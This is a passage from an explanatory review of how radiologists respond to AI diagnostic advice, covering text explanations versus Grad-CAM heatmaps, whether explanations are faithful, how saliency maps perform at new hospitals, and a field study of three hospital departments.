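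Neither remedy is enough. A cleaner experiment would give all the radiologists the same diagnoses, taken from GPT-4's step-by-step answers, but show the steps to only half of them.

### Text and heatmaps with the same advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser and colleagues had already varied the explanation while keeping the advice equally accurate. Their participants were 85 doctors and medical students, mainly from Britain and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia: 20 with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

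A single image classifier made all the suggestions, although participants believed they were working with four different AI models. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the classifier was right 70 per cent of the time in every condition. The software that wrote the explanations was trained on sentences from real radiology reports.

Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. An explanation for a wrong suggestion can still score well if it points to signs on the X-ray relevant to the suggested disease. In one case the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs). The explanations scored highly and misled participants into agreeing.

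Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants with text explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The danger was greatest when a wrong suggestion came with a relatively correct text, which raised agreement with the suggestion by 10.1 points compared with no explanation. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because they agreed with the suggestion anyway.

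Text combined with a heatmap worked best when good explanations accompanied correct suggestions and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones. In those cases, the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. This benefit remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but some of the study's other effects did not, so some caution is warranted about the exact overreliance figures.

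Participants liked text explanations most and heatmaps least. On average, they guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17 per cent less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. They took longer with text (42.8 seconds per X-ray) than without an explanation (36.0 seconds), but spent no extra time on explanations that contained errors.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. The 12.2 points are the difference between AI with reasoning and no AI at all, whereas Kayser's team compared AI with text to the same AI without it. The nearest equivalent in the radiologists' experiment is the comparison between reasoning and a plain diagnosis. With reasoning, radiologists followed right advice 92.4 per cent of the time, up from 88.9 per cent, and wrong advice about 30 per cent of the time, up from about 28 per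 cent. Those changes are too small to prove anything, but they are in the same direction as the finding by Kayser's team that text makes people somewhat readier to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right.

The AI's errors also differed between the experiments. Kayser's participants were most at risk of being misled when a wrong diagnosis came with an accurate description. In the reasoning group, every wrong diagnosis came with faulty reasoning, so no radiologist saw that combination. A model that described a scan well and then drew the wrong conclusion might have misled many more of them.

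Expertise probably matters too, because practising radiologists have more knowledge than medical students for judging a persuasive explanation. The task probably matters as well. An AI can help a radiologist much more when she is typing a diagnosis from scratch, because it may name a disease she had not considered, than when she only has to accept or reject a named finding.

The least obvious difference may be access to the evidence. The text of the case about the woman with the painful eye stated what the scans had found, so a radiologist could check nearly every step of the reasoning against a few sentences. Kayser's participants had to check the written claims against the X-ray itself, which was the skill they were still learning. A heatmap beside the text gave them a place to start looking, which may be why the combination did better than text alone.

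### Experiments with newer models

A study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in *Radiology* in August 2026 bears on two of these differences, the quality of the explanation and the expertise of the reader. According to *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, ten readers judged 100 chest cases with advice from one of two models. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions and was right in 76 per cent of cases. GPT-4o, an older model, worked from the images and was right in 27 per cent.

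Better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject right suggestions, but also multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. A reader who would otherwise accept 30 per cent of wrong suggestions would then accept about 42 per cent. Greater expertise multiplied the same odds by 0.54, which would lower 30 per cent to about 19 per cent. In one case, the model mistook a rare tumour of the lung's lining for a different cancer and gave a persuasive rationale, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another, three of five readers had missed a fungal infection, but all five got it right after seeing the model's answer.

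This is the best evidence that both earlier findings can be true at once, but it is a correlation, because nobody assigned good and bad reasons at random. A model may write its most convincing reasons for the mistakes that would be hardest to spot even without those reasons.

Making physicians check the evidence may not stop them from relying on wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians saw citations with every answer and had to decide whether each one supported it. Their reliance on the answers differed sharply depending on that judgement. The figure for wrong advice with a citation they judged supportive rests on only 23 decisions, but these physicians had just read the source and been explicitly asked to assess it.

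AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a study of brain scans in which a language model improved accuracy less for more experienced readers. The model based its suggestions on what readers entered, and these suggestions were more accurate when the reader had more experience. Novices, who needed the most help, therefore received the least accurate suggestions, and Song's results suggest that such readers are also the most likely to accept wrong ones.

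Developers have built models to write out their reasoning about scans. Radiologists who tried the model in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reported that when they got only a label such as "collapsed lung", they still had to go back to the image to find and describe the problem. They saved substantial time with the full reasoning, but it came with a draft report they could copy and edit, which may explain much of the saving. For *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a similar model for CT scans, radiologists gave an average rating of 4.75, close to "strongly agree", to the statement that the reasoning was correct about key observations, but only 2.60 to the statement that the AI had found something they had missed. They had read each scan carefully first, which a radiologist with a full day's list may not do. The developers say that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

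### Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer

High ratings like these show that the sentences match the scan, but not that they describe how the model reached its answer. Kayser and colleagues call an explanation correct if its medical facts are true, plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can be correct and plausible without being faithful.

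The software in Kayser's experiment shows how this can happen. The classifier chose the finding first. The text generator then received that finding, along with data from the image, and wrote a justification in the style of a radiology report. The justification can't have led to the finding, because the classifier had already chosen it.

GPT-4's answer about the woman's eye similarly opens with the diagnosis, melanoma, and then lists the reasons. Each word a language model writes can depend only on what came before, so the listed steps can't have helped GPT-4 reach the diagnosis it had already written. The model may still have used the same facts internally, but the text doesn't prove that. Nearly all of those facts also appear in the case text, so a reader can't tell from the steps whether GPT-4 used the scan. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge, citing Madsen and colleagues, that unfaithful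 explanations are of little help in verifying a model's reasoning.

Researchers can test for faithfulness by changing the input. For example, they could give a model the same X-ray twice, once with the patient's age as 45 and once as 85. If the diagnosis changes from a clear chest to pneumonia but the explanation mentions only a shadow in the lung, the explanation has left out the effect of the patient's age. Researchers can also alter one of the written steps before the model answers. If the answer stays the same whatever the step contains, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

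A correct but unfaithful explanation can still help a radiologist assess the patient in front of her. If the text mentions a shadow in the lower left lung, she can look for it, and the shadow is evidence however the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters more when she or her hospital must decide how far to trust the model with the next patient. The Michigan team's biased model, which predicted pneumonia from old age, at least produced heatmaps that highlighted the bones. A text generator trained on radiology reports would probably have justified the same predictions by describing the lungs, because radiologists don't diagnose pneumonia from age.

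## Heatmaps when a model moves to another hospital

Radiologists drew ChestAId's boxes by hand, but real diagnostic software has to compute its heatmaps. This software often runs at hospitals whose patients and scanners differ from those in its training data, and models often perform worse there. Heatmaps help catch the resulting errors only if they tend to highlight the wrong area when the model is wrong.

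### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Most heatmaps in this section come from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). They designed it for convolutional networks, image classifiers that pass many small filters over a picture. In the last layer of filters, each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern appears. The network combines these maps into one score for each finding, such as pneumonia.

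Grad-CAM starts from that score and works backwards. It calculates how much the score would change if the number in one cell of a feature map rose slightly, and averages this over all the cells. The average is the feature map's weight:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

L(i,j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k(i,j) )

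| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | The network's score for the finding, before conversion into a probability |
| A_k(i,j) | The number in row i, column j of feature map k |
| ∂y/∂A_k(i,j) | How fast y changes as that number rises |
| Z | The number of cells in a feature map |
| α_k | The weight of feature map k for this finding |
| Σ_ij, Σ_k | A sum over all cells, and a sum over all feature maps |
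| ReLU | A function that replaces negative numbers with zero |
| L(i,j) | The heat in row i, column j |

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights for pneumonia of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell over the lower left lung, the maps contain 4 and 1, so the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. In a cell over the shoulder, they contain 1 and 5, so the total is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, which ReLU changes to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals because those areas probably belong to some other class. The software then stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

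The stretching makes a heatmap look more precise than it is. One of the networks discussed below turns an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels into feature maps of 10 × 10 cells, so each cell covers one per cent of the image. A small nodule or a thin fracture line fills only a fraction of a cell.

The same research also uses LIME and SHAP. LIME repeatedly hides different patches of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. SHAP compares the image with a set of background images and divides the difference in output among the pixels.

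### Two models at three sites

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested the safeguard directly. They trained two models, a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), on X-rays from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another.

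They then ran both models on 21,834 other X-rays from NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital in California and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For every X-ray, each model either flagged or did not flag each of up to 12 findings, which made 303,768 decisions per model. Panels of three or five radiologists had decided the correct answers for Stanford and Hanoi. The NIH answers came from an automatic search of radiology reports and contain more mistakes.

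Both models could still rank X-rays by how likely they were to show a finding, but the thresholds for flagging a finding worked poorly at the new hospitals. At NIH, the convolutional network caught 42 per cent of cases of oedema, which is fluid in the lungs. At Stanford, with the same threshold, it caught less than 1 per cent, and the transformer caught none. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the flags were false alarms, depending on the model and the site, so a heatmap that helped a radiologist pick them out would have been very useful.

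### Where the heatmaps pointed

Researchers often count a heatmap as a hit if its hottest point lies inside the outline a radiologist has drawn around the finding. On 520 findings at Stanford, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5 per cent for the convolutional network and 38.1 per cent for the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, it fell inside the outline 88.8 per cent of the time.

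The averages combine very different results for different findings. An enlarged heart fills the middle of the chest and is hard to miss, and the convolutional network's heatmaps hit it 96 per cent of the time at NIH. In Hanoi, they hit thickening of the pleura, the thin lining around the lungs, 5 per cent of the time.

Researchers have known about this gap for some years. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten common findings. The radiologists' marks at Stanford come from that project. All seven methods did consistently worse than radiologists, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*, an article for AuntMinnie. Grad-CAM did worst relative to radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes. It located findings better when the model was more confident.

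Some studies report much better heatmaps. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the tumour in 91 per cent of cases, and three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent when they saw the heatmaps. But they had read the same scans without heatmaps first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the scans a second time. Heatmaps may also work better for a lung tumour on CT than for a faint shadow on a flat X-ray.

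Another common test, clinician review of heatmaps, is weaker than it seems. Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and found that 95 per cent matched the expected area at least partly. But all 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the review did not test whether heatmaps look different when the model is wrong, which a radiologist would need to know to catch errors.

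### Whether heatmaps exposed false alarms

To compare tens of thousands of right and wrong flags, Chapagai and colleagues needed a number for how plausible a heatmap looks. They used anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest region ÷ share of the image that the region covers

Suppose the chest region covers 60 per cent of an X-ray and contains 90 per cent of the heat. Enrichment is then 90/60 = 1.5. Heat spread evenly across the picture would give 60/60 = 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the picture corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. If a second hospital crops its X-rays so that the chest fills 75 per cent of the picture, the share of evenly spread heat inside the chest rises from 60 to 75 per cent, although the model is behaving no differently, and enrichment stays at 1.

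If implausible heatmaps revealed false alarms, correct flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The first row of the next table shows how often this was true for the convolutional network when one correct flag and one wrong flag are drawn at random. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The second row shows the same comparison for the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for a flag.

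| Correct flag has the higher value | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was almost uninformative at NIH and Stanford. It was somewhat informative in Hanoi, though less so than confidence. For the transformer, it stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 at every site.

A weak signal can still be useful if it adds information to a stronger one. The researchers therefore built an error detector, a formula that estimates from several signals how likely a flag is to be correct. One version used the model's confidence and whether the model gave a similar answer for the mirror image of the X-ray. The other also used enrichment. They fitted both on half of the NIH test patients and tested them on the other half and at the new sites. Out of 1,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong flag, adding enrichment never put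 more than 5 additional pairs in the right order, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 11.

When the researchers replaced the last part of each trained model with random numbers, the heatmaps changed almost completely, so they depend on what the models have learned. But false alarms are also responses to something in the chest. If the network mistakes a rib crossing a blood vessel for a nodule, the heatmap highlights that spot, well inside the lung. The convolutional network's typical enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and incorrect flags.

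The way these heatmaps are calculated also gives reason to expect little from them as a second opinion. The convolutional network gets its score by averaging each feature map and adding up the averages with fixed weights. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the heatmap's cells therefore add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The heatmap shows the same evidence as the score, spread over the image. The location of that evidence could still have been informative, but the researchers learned little from it about whether a flag was correct.

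### Why the detector got worse in Hanoi

In Hanoi, adding enrichment to the convolutional network's error detector lowered its performance by 0.023, even though Hanoi was the only site where enrichment on its own was informative. The detector was fitted at NIH, where, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitting gave enrichment a negative weight of −0.071. That weight hurt performance in Hanoi because flags with more concentrated heatmaps were more often right there.

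Two Hanoi flags might differ only in their heatmaps, with enrichment one standard deviation above average for the first and one below for the second. The detector transferred from NIH would give the first flag about 13 per cent lower odds of being correct than the second. When the researchers refitted the detector with Hanoi's own answers, the weight on enrichment became +0.348, which makes the first flag's odds about twice the second's. The transferred detector therefore lowered the odds for flags with higher enrichment when it should have raised them. The damage was modest only because the transferred weight was small.

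LIME and SHAP moved in the same direction between NIH and Hanoi, so the reversal is not specific to Grad-CAM. Chapagai and colleagues are less sure of the cause, but they suspect the mix of findings. Some invented figures show how that could happen.

| Flagged finding | Heatmaps | Correct flags at hospital A | Correct flags at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Concentrated | 30% | 70% |
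| Thickened pleura | Diffuse | 40% | 40% |

A doctor who looks only at flags for enlarged hearts can't use the heatmaps to tell correct flags from errors, since all of those heatmaps are concentrated. But when flags for all findings are pooled, concentrated heatmaps go with errors at hospital A and with correct flags at hospital B. The real data fit this account fairly well, since within single findings, enrichment separated correct flags from errors about as well as a coin toss at both NIH and Hanoi. Differences in the X-rays may also have contributed. So may the faulty NIH labels, since some of the "false alarms" at NIH were probably real findings that the reports did not mention.

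A hospital could avoid the wrong sign by fitting the detector to its own patients. That takes a sample of X-rays with known answers, and even then enrichment produced no reliable improvement for flagged findings. It helped somewhat with findings the models had missed, at both new sites for the convolutional network and at Stanford for the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use such a sample to reset the thresholds, and what happened with oedema seems to support this.

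Confidence was a better guide than enrichment to which flags were false alarms. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the convolutional network's flags were false alarms. The share was 42.1 per cent in the half with the highest confidence and 50.3 per cent in the half with the highest enrichment. At NIH, choosing the half with the highest enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

The study is a preprint, and enrichment is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgment because it measures only whether the heat is inside the chest. Heat on the ribs and spine, like that from the Michigan team's biased model, would mostly count as well placed. So would heat at the top of the lung when the model has flagged fluid at the bottom, a mismatch that a radiologist could see. No radiologists judged the heatmaps, so a trained reader might get more from them.

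### What radiologists do with poor heatmaps

In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists judged 300 breast ultrasound cases alone, then judged them again with an AI more than two weeks later. The AI gave a probability of cancer, three candidate grades on the standard scale of suspicion, and a heatmap. The radiologists also rated how much of the lesion each heatmap covered.

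With the AI, the radiologists recognised 74.0 per cent of the cancers, up from 67.9 per cent, and were right about slightly more of the benign lesions. The AI alone recognised 84.6 per cent of the cancers, so the radiologists must have rejected a good deal of correct advice. Heatmaps might contribute to this. In one case, the AI correctly called a lesion malignant, but seven of the eight radiologists thought the heatmap was in the wrong place, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign.

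It would be a mistake to generalise from this case, since the researchers describe seven others and they do not all follow the pattern.

| AI's call | Thought the heatmap misplaced | What the radiologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, correct | 7 of 8 | 7 kept "benign", 1 switched to "malignant" |
| Malignant, wrong | 6 of 8 | 6 kept "benign", 2 switched to "malignant" |
| Malignant, correct | 8 of 8 | 4 switched from "benign" to "malignant" |
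| Malignant, correct | 8 of 8 | 4 switched from "benign" to "malignant" |
| Benign, correct | 8 of 8 | 3 switched from "malignant" to "benign" |
| Benign, correct | 8 of 8 | 3 switched from "malignant" to "benign" |
| Benign, wrong | None | 6 kept "malignant", 1 switched to "benign" |
| Benign, correct | None | 5 kept "malignant" |

In the second case, the same reluctance kept six radiologists from accepting a false alarm. In the next four, several radiologists followed the AI's correct advice even though all eight thought its heatmap was misplaced. In the last two, most rejected the advice although they had no complaint about the heatmap.

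These examples fit poorly with Zhong and colleagues' claim that radiologists changed their grades only when they thought the heatmap showed a relevant area. The researchers see this as a possible protection against relying on bad advice. Yet in the third case in the table, three radiologists raised their grades despite a heatmap they considered misplaced. Most changes did occur with heatmaps that the radiologists rated well, but that would be expected even if the ratings had no bearing on the changes, because the radiologists rated more than 70 per cent of all heatmaps that way.

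It is also unclear which judgement came first. A radiologist who is sure that a lesion is benign may call the heatmap misplaced because she rejects the diagnosis. To test whether the heatmap's quality affects radiologists' trust in the diagnosis, researchers would have to show the same correct advice with a good heatmap to some radiologists and with a bad one to others. The breast study also had no group that saw the AI's advice without heatmaps, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the heatmaps.

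Radiologists gave fuller reasons for disliking heatmaps in a study of distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle-wasting diseases. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that classified MRI scans as healthy or diseased with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers generated heatmaps with their own method, which combines a view of the whole scan with a view of small patches. Seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience then assessed five of the heatmaps.

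A senior radiologist had outlined the diseased muscle on the five scans. On average, 30 per cent of the heat fell inside the outline, but the share ranged from 6 to 80 per cent across the scans. The seven radiologists also marked the diseased areas, and between 48 and 97 per cent of what each marked lay inside the senior radiologist's outlines.

The radiologists complained that the heatmaps were too generic, coloured areas outside the muscle, and missed parts of it. One had expected the colour to be more symmetrical. A few comments were more positive, and some radiologists found individual heatmaps fairly useful. But none of the seven agreed that the heatmaps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model itself, and the other two said they tended to distrust it.

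Part of the disagreement was among the radiologists. On the fifth scan, 84 per cent of the heat fell inside the area one radiologist had marked and none fell inside another's. Whether a heatmap looks misplaced can therefore depend on which radiologist is judging it.

The radiologists only gave opinions and did not diagnose patients with the model's help, so nobody knows whether they would have rejected its advice. With seven people and five images, the exact proportions also mean little. Still, their verdict on the model is striking given its accuracy, and another of the team's tests suggests that the heatmaps were a poor guide to what the model relied on. The researchers blurred each scan bit by bit, starting with either the areas the heatmap marked as most important or those it marked as least important. If the heatmaps had been right, the model's confidence should have fallen much sooner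 when the most important areas were blurred first. On average, the order made almost no difference. The radiologists may have been right about the heatmaps, but the heatmaps' flaws gave them little reason to doubt the diagnoses.

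## Unexplained AI results in three radiology departments of one hospital

Most participants in the experiments so far saw explanations because researchers were testing them, but at work a radiologist may get only a mark on an image or a number. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied what radiologists did with such results at a large US teaching hospital, which the researchers call Urbanside. For ten months from January 2019, they watched 40 radiologists in the chest, breast and paediatric departments work on more than 1,000 cases, and interviewed some of them.

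Each department had its own AI tool, built on neural networks. In published tests, the two cancer tools had detected cancer about as well as radiologists. The bone age tool had agreed with radiologists more than 95 per cent of the time on whether a child's bone age was normal. None of the tools explained its results. Radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI result, as in the sequential experiments described earlier, so the observers could see whether the result changed their minds.

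### Lung nodules on CT

A CT scan shows the chest as a stack of thin cross-sectional slices. Nodules and blood vessels that run through a slice both appear as small white circles, and one scan can contain hundreds of them. To tell them apart, a radiologist scrolls through the neighbouring slices to see whether the circle continues, as a vessel does, or ends abruptly, as a nodule does. She can also change the contrast and look for the same spot on earlier scans. Urbanside's chest radiologists worried a lot about missing a nodule, especially behind the ribs.

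When the radiologist clicked an icon, the AI tool drew circles around suspected nodules. In most of the cases the researchers observed, the circles did not match her findings. Sometimes the tool left out a nodule she had found, but more often it circled spots she had not reported.

A radiologist the researchers call Dr. T had finished his own reading of a scan when the tool circled three spots that he had not counted as nodules. The circles puzzled him, and nothing on the screen explained them. He went back to the scan and examined each spot. Radiologists in his department did this by zooming in, scrolling through the surrounding slices, adjusting the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and checking whether it had changed since earlier scans. Dr. T concluded that one circle was wrong and the other two marked nodules, which he added to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues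 do not report what later happened to the patient, so we can't tell whether he was right to change his mind.

The researchers call such checks AI interrogation practices, the things experts do to relate an AI's claim to their own. These checks can also lead radiologists to reject the AI's result. Dr. F looked at two unexpected circles, recognised parts of bones that can resemble nodules, and overruled the tool. Radiologists who rejected a circle after checking it felt more confident in their diagnosis than before, although this does not prove they were more accurate.

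Checking the circles took extra time, but the chest radiologists thought it was worthwhile. When a technical fault stopped the results for one scan from loading, Dr. V messaged the technician, then phoned, and read another case while she waited. After learning the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the AI.

### Cancer on mammograms

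Each breast radiologist at Urbanside read the images of more than 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each patient on average. A mammogram consisted of four two-dimensional and four three-dimensional X-ray images. Small abnormalities are hard to find in breast tissue, but these radiologists agonised more over whether an abnormality was malignant.

The breast radiologists' AI tool marked the places it classified as malignant. A star stood for a mass, a triangle for calcifications (flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) and a plus sign for both. The breast radiologists therefore learned slightly more from each mark than the chest radiologists did from each circle, but they made much less use of the marks.

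The tool disagreed with the radiologist in the large majority of observed cases, usually by marking additional areas. Radiologists glanced at these marks and dismissed most of them as scars, harmless calcifications or masses already visible on earlier mammograms. Dr. G called this "blowing off" the results.

Quick dismissals of this kind may be reasonable. The radiologist had just examined the same tissue herself, and she knew the patient's history. *Invisible to Machines* (Anichini, Natali and Cabitza, 2024) analyses the clinical use of two other detection tools and argues that doctors need to know the context of an anomaly to decide whether it is a sign of disease, and that the AI does not process this context. A radiologist who knows that a mass has looked the same for years hardly needs to find out why the software marked it.

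Breast radiologists also disregarded the tool when it left an area unmarked. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of a suspicious spot that the tool had not marked. A week later, Dr. L looked at new images and judged the spot benign. If the first radiologist had relied on the AI, the patient might have avoided the second visit. But a radiologist who skips further tests whenever the tool shows no mark will also miss any cancer the tool fails to mark. Dr. I said that a clean result could not justify cancelling a biopsy.

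### Bone age on a hand X-ray

When a child's growth or puberty is delayed, a doctor may ask a radiologist how mature the child's bones are. The radiologist compares one X-ray of the hand and wrist with a textbook that has a standard image for each year of age. Urbanside's paediatric radiologists did this seven or eight times a day. They thought it was a simple task and looked forward to having software help with it.

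The AI tool entered an exact age in the draft report, such as "6 years 4 months", and classified that age as normal or abnormal. It did not mark any part of the X-ray. The tool's age roughly matched the radiologist's in about a third of cases. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because radiologists worked in whole years while the tool also gave months. The published 95 per cent agreement also covered only whether the age was normal, and a radiologist and the tool can disagree by a year and still both classify the child as normal.

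Dr. D once judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, while the tool estimated between 9 and 10, closer to 10. She looked again at the same X-ray and textbook to find out why, but learned nothing new and kept her estimate. Another time, she and a colleague wondered whether the tool relied on the wrist bones, which would have given them a reason to disagree with it, but they had no way to tell.

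The researchers later learned from published papers that developers could have produced heatmaps for this tool, but Urbanside had not installed them. A heatmap centred on the wrist would have given Dr. D something specific to consider, if it accurately showed what the tool relied on.

Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that radiologists in the breast and paediatric departments mostly ignored AI results or accepted them with little reflection. In every case they describe in detail, the radiologist ignored or rejected the result. Breast radiologists dismissed marks after a brief look, while Dr. D tried to understand the AI's answer before rejecting it. They describe no case in either department of someone blindly accepting a result, so their evidence that this happened is much weaker.

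### Why only the chest radiologists changed their minds

| | Chest | Breast | Paediatric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CT scan in thin slices | Four flat and four 3D images | One X-ray |
| AI result | Circles around suspected nodules | Stars, triangles and plus signs | An age, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| Radiologists' main worry | Overlooking a nodule | Misjudging whether an abnormality is malignant | Little worry |
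| AI disagreed | In most cases | In the large majority | In about two-thirds |
| Usual response | Examined each spot and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them | Looked at the X-ray again and kept own estimate |

Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to interrogation practices, which only the chest radiologists had. This is true, but it comes close to restating what happened, because a radiologist who does not examine a mark is unlikely to change her mind about it. It also does not explain why only one department examined the marks. General attitudes to AI do not seem to be the reason, since Lebovitz and colleagues found them similar in all three departments and among junior and senior staff. The researchers suggest that whether a radiologist examines the marks depends instead on whether the AI reduces her uncertainty, how much time she has, and how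 much she can check from her images.

The lack of further images probably explains much of what happened with bone age, where Dr. D had a single X-ray and had already used it. It explains less about the breast department, where radiologists had three-dimensional views, earlier mammograms, medical records and sometimes ultrasound or MRI. They used all of this evidence for their own readings, but they had very little time and seldom went back to it to check an AI mark.

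Another possibility is that the breast tool was worse. The researchers did not measure how often each tool was right at Urbanside, and published accuracy is not enough to compare them, because a tool can find most cancers and still make many useless marks. The chest radiologists kept checking circles because, as Dr. V put it, "every now and then it picks up something real", while the breast radiologists had spent years looking at marks that were mostly useless.

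Mammography tools can disagree with radiologists less often than at Urbanside. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a reader study in Singapore, the most experienced radiologists agreed with the AI on 84 per cent of readings. The AI was right in 174 of the 319 readings where they disagreed (55 per cent), mostly because a radiologist had missed a cancer. Ignoring that tool would have been a mistake, at least on the study's cases. The comparison with Urbanside is rough, because the tools differed and a single extra mark could count as a disagreement at Urbanside.

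Even a good AI tool may rarely help a radiologist who screens healthy women find an additional cancer. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes a screening programme in which AI served as an additional reader after two humans and found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day would find one additional cancer every 6 to 14 days and might have to look at a great many false marks in between. The tool could find more additional cancers where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, but she could still easily lose patience with it.

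Missing a finding could leave a cancer untreated in both the chest and breast departments, so that risk cannot explain why they differed. A less serious risk may partly explain the lower effort on bone age, where the result helps doctors decide about growth hormone treatment. But accepting a wrong mark probably had different consequences in the two cancer departments. Almost everyone has lung nodules, according to one of the chest radiologists, and most are harmless. When Dr. T accepted two circles, he added two nodules to his list and could still judge each one benign. Accepting a mark on a mammogram would more often mean calling a woman back for tests.

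The marks also suited the chest radiologists' problem better. A radiologist worried about overlooking a nodule can use a circle that shows where to look, even without a reason. A star is little help to a radiologist who has already seen an abnormality and can't decide whether it is cancer, because she needs to know why the software marked it as malignant. On this account, a missing explanation did the most harm where radiologists were unsure what a finding meant. Lebovitz and colleagues' observations fit this idea, but they did not test it.

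They could hardly have tested it at one hospital, because the three departments differed in images, tools, workload and the kind of judgement required. A better test would change one thing at a time, for instance by giving breast radiologists an extra two minutes for a random half of their patients, or by adding heatmaps to a random half of the bone age results. The hospital also had too little information about patients' later health to show whether the chest radiologists' changes improved their diagnoses.

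The Urbanside case shows that radiologists can use unexplained results, but that good published accuracy is not enough to make them do so. The departments shared a hospital and a legal system, so neither can account for the differences between them. Urbanside had leading experts and ample resources, and Lebovitz and colleagues suspect that hospitals with less expertise and fewer resources would engage with AI results even less.

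### Tools with heatmaps, scores and written reasons

More recent studies of tools that do offer some explanation report much the same range of behaviour, from careful checking to outright neglect. None of them compared the same tool with and without its explanations.

The largest study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), analysed records from a US hospital system with eight sites. The hospital system's AI tool searches chest CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. When the tool finds one, it displays an orange alert and the most important slice of the scan, with a heatmap over the suspicious area. The records cover 62,915 scans read by 187 radiologists after the hospital system adopted the tool.

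The system recorded when a radiologist moved the cursor over the slice with the heatmap. The typical radiologist did so for only 32 per cent of alerts. This is an imperfect measure, because a radiologist can look at the heatmap without moving the cursor over it or go straight to the full scan. In surveys and interviews, radiologists tend to say they want such heatmap displays. In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, for example, they especially valued heatmaps and boxes.

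For every 1,000 scans, the results were roughly as follows.

| | Radiologist found a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI found a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI found no clot | 16 | 878 |

Radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of the AI's positive results (89 of 106) and 98 per cent of its negative ones (878 of 894). They disagreed with 17 positive results and 16 negative ones, so the percentages differ mainly because clots are rare. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but two radiologists who never saw each other's reports could produce the same figures. High agreement therefore does not show that anyone used the AI's results or its heatmaps.

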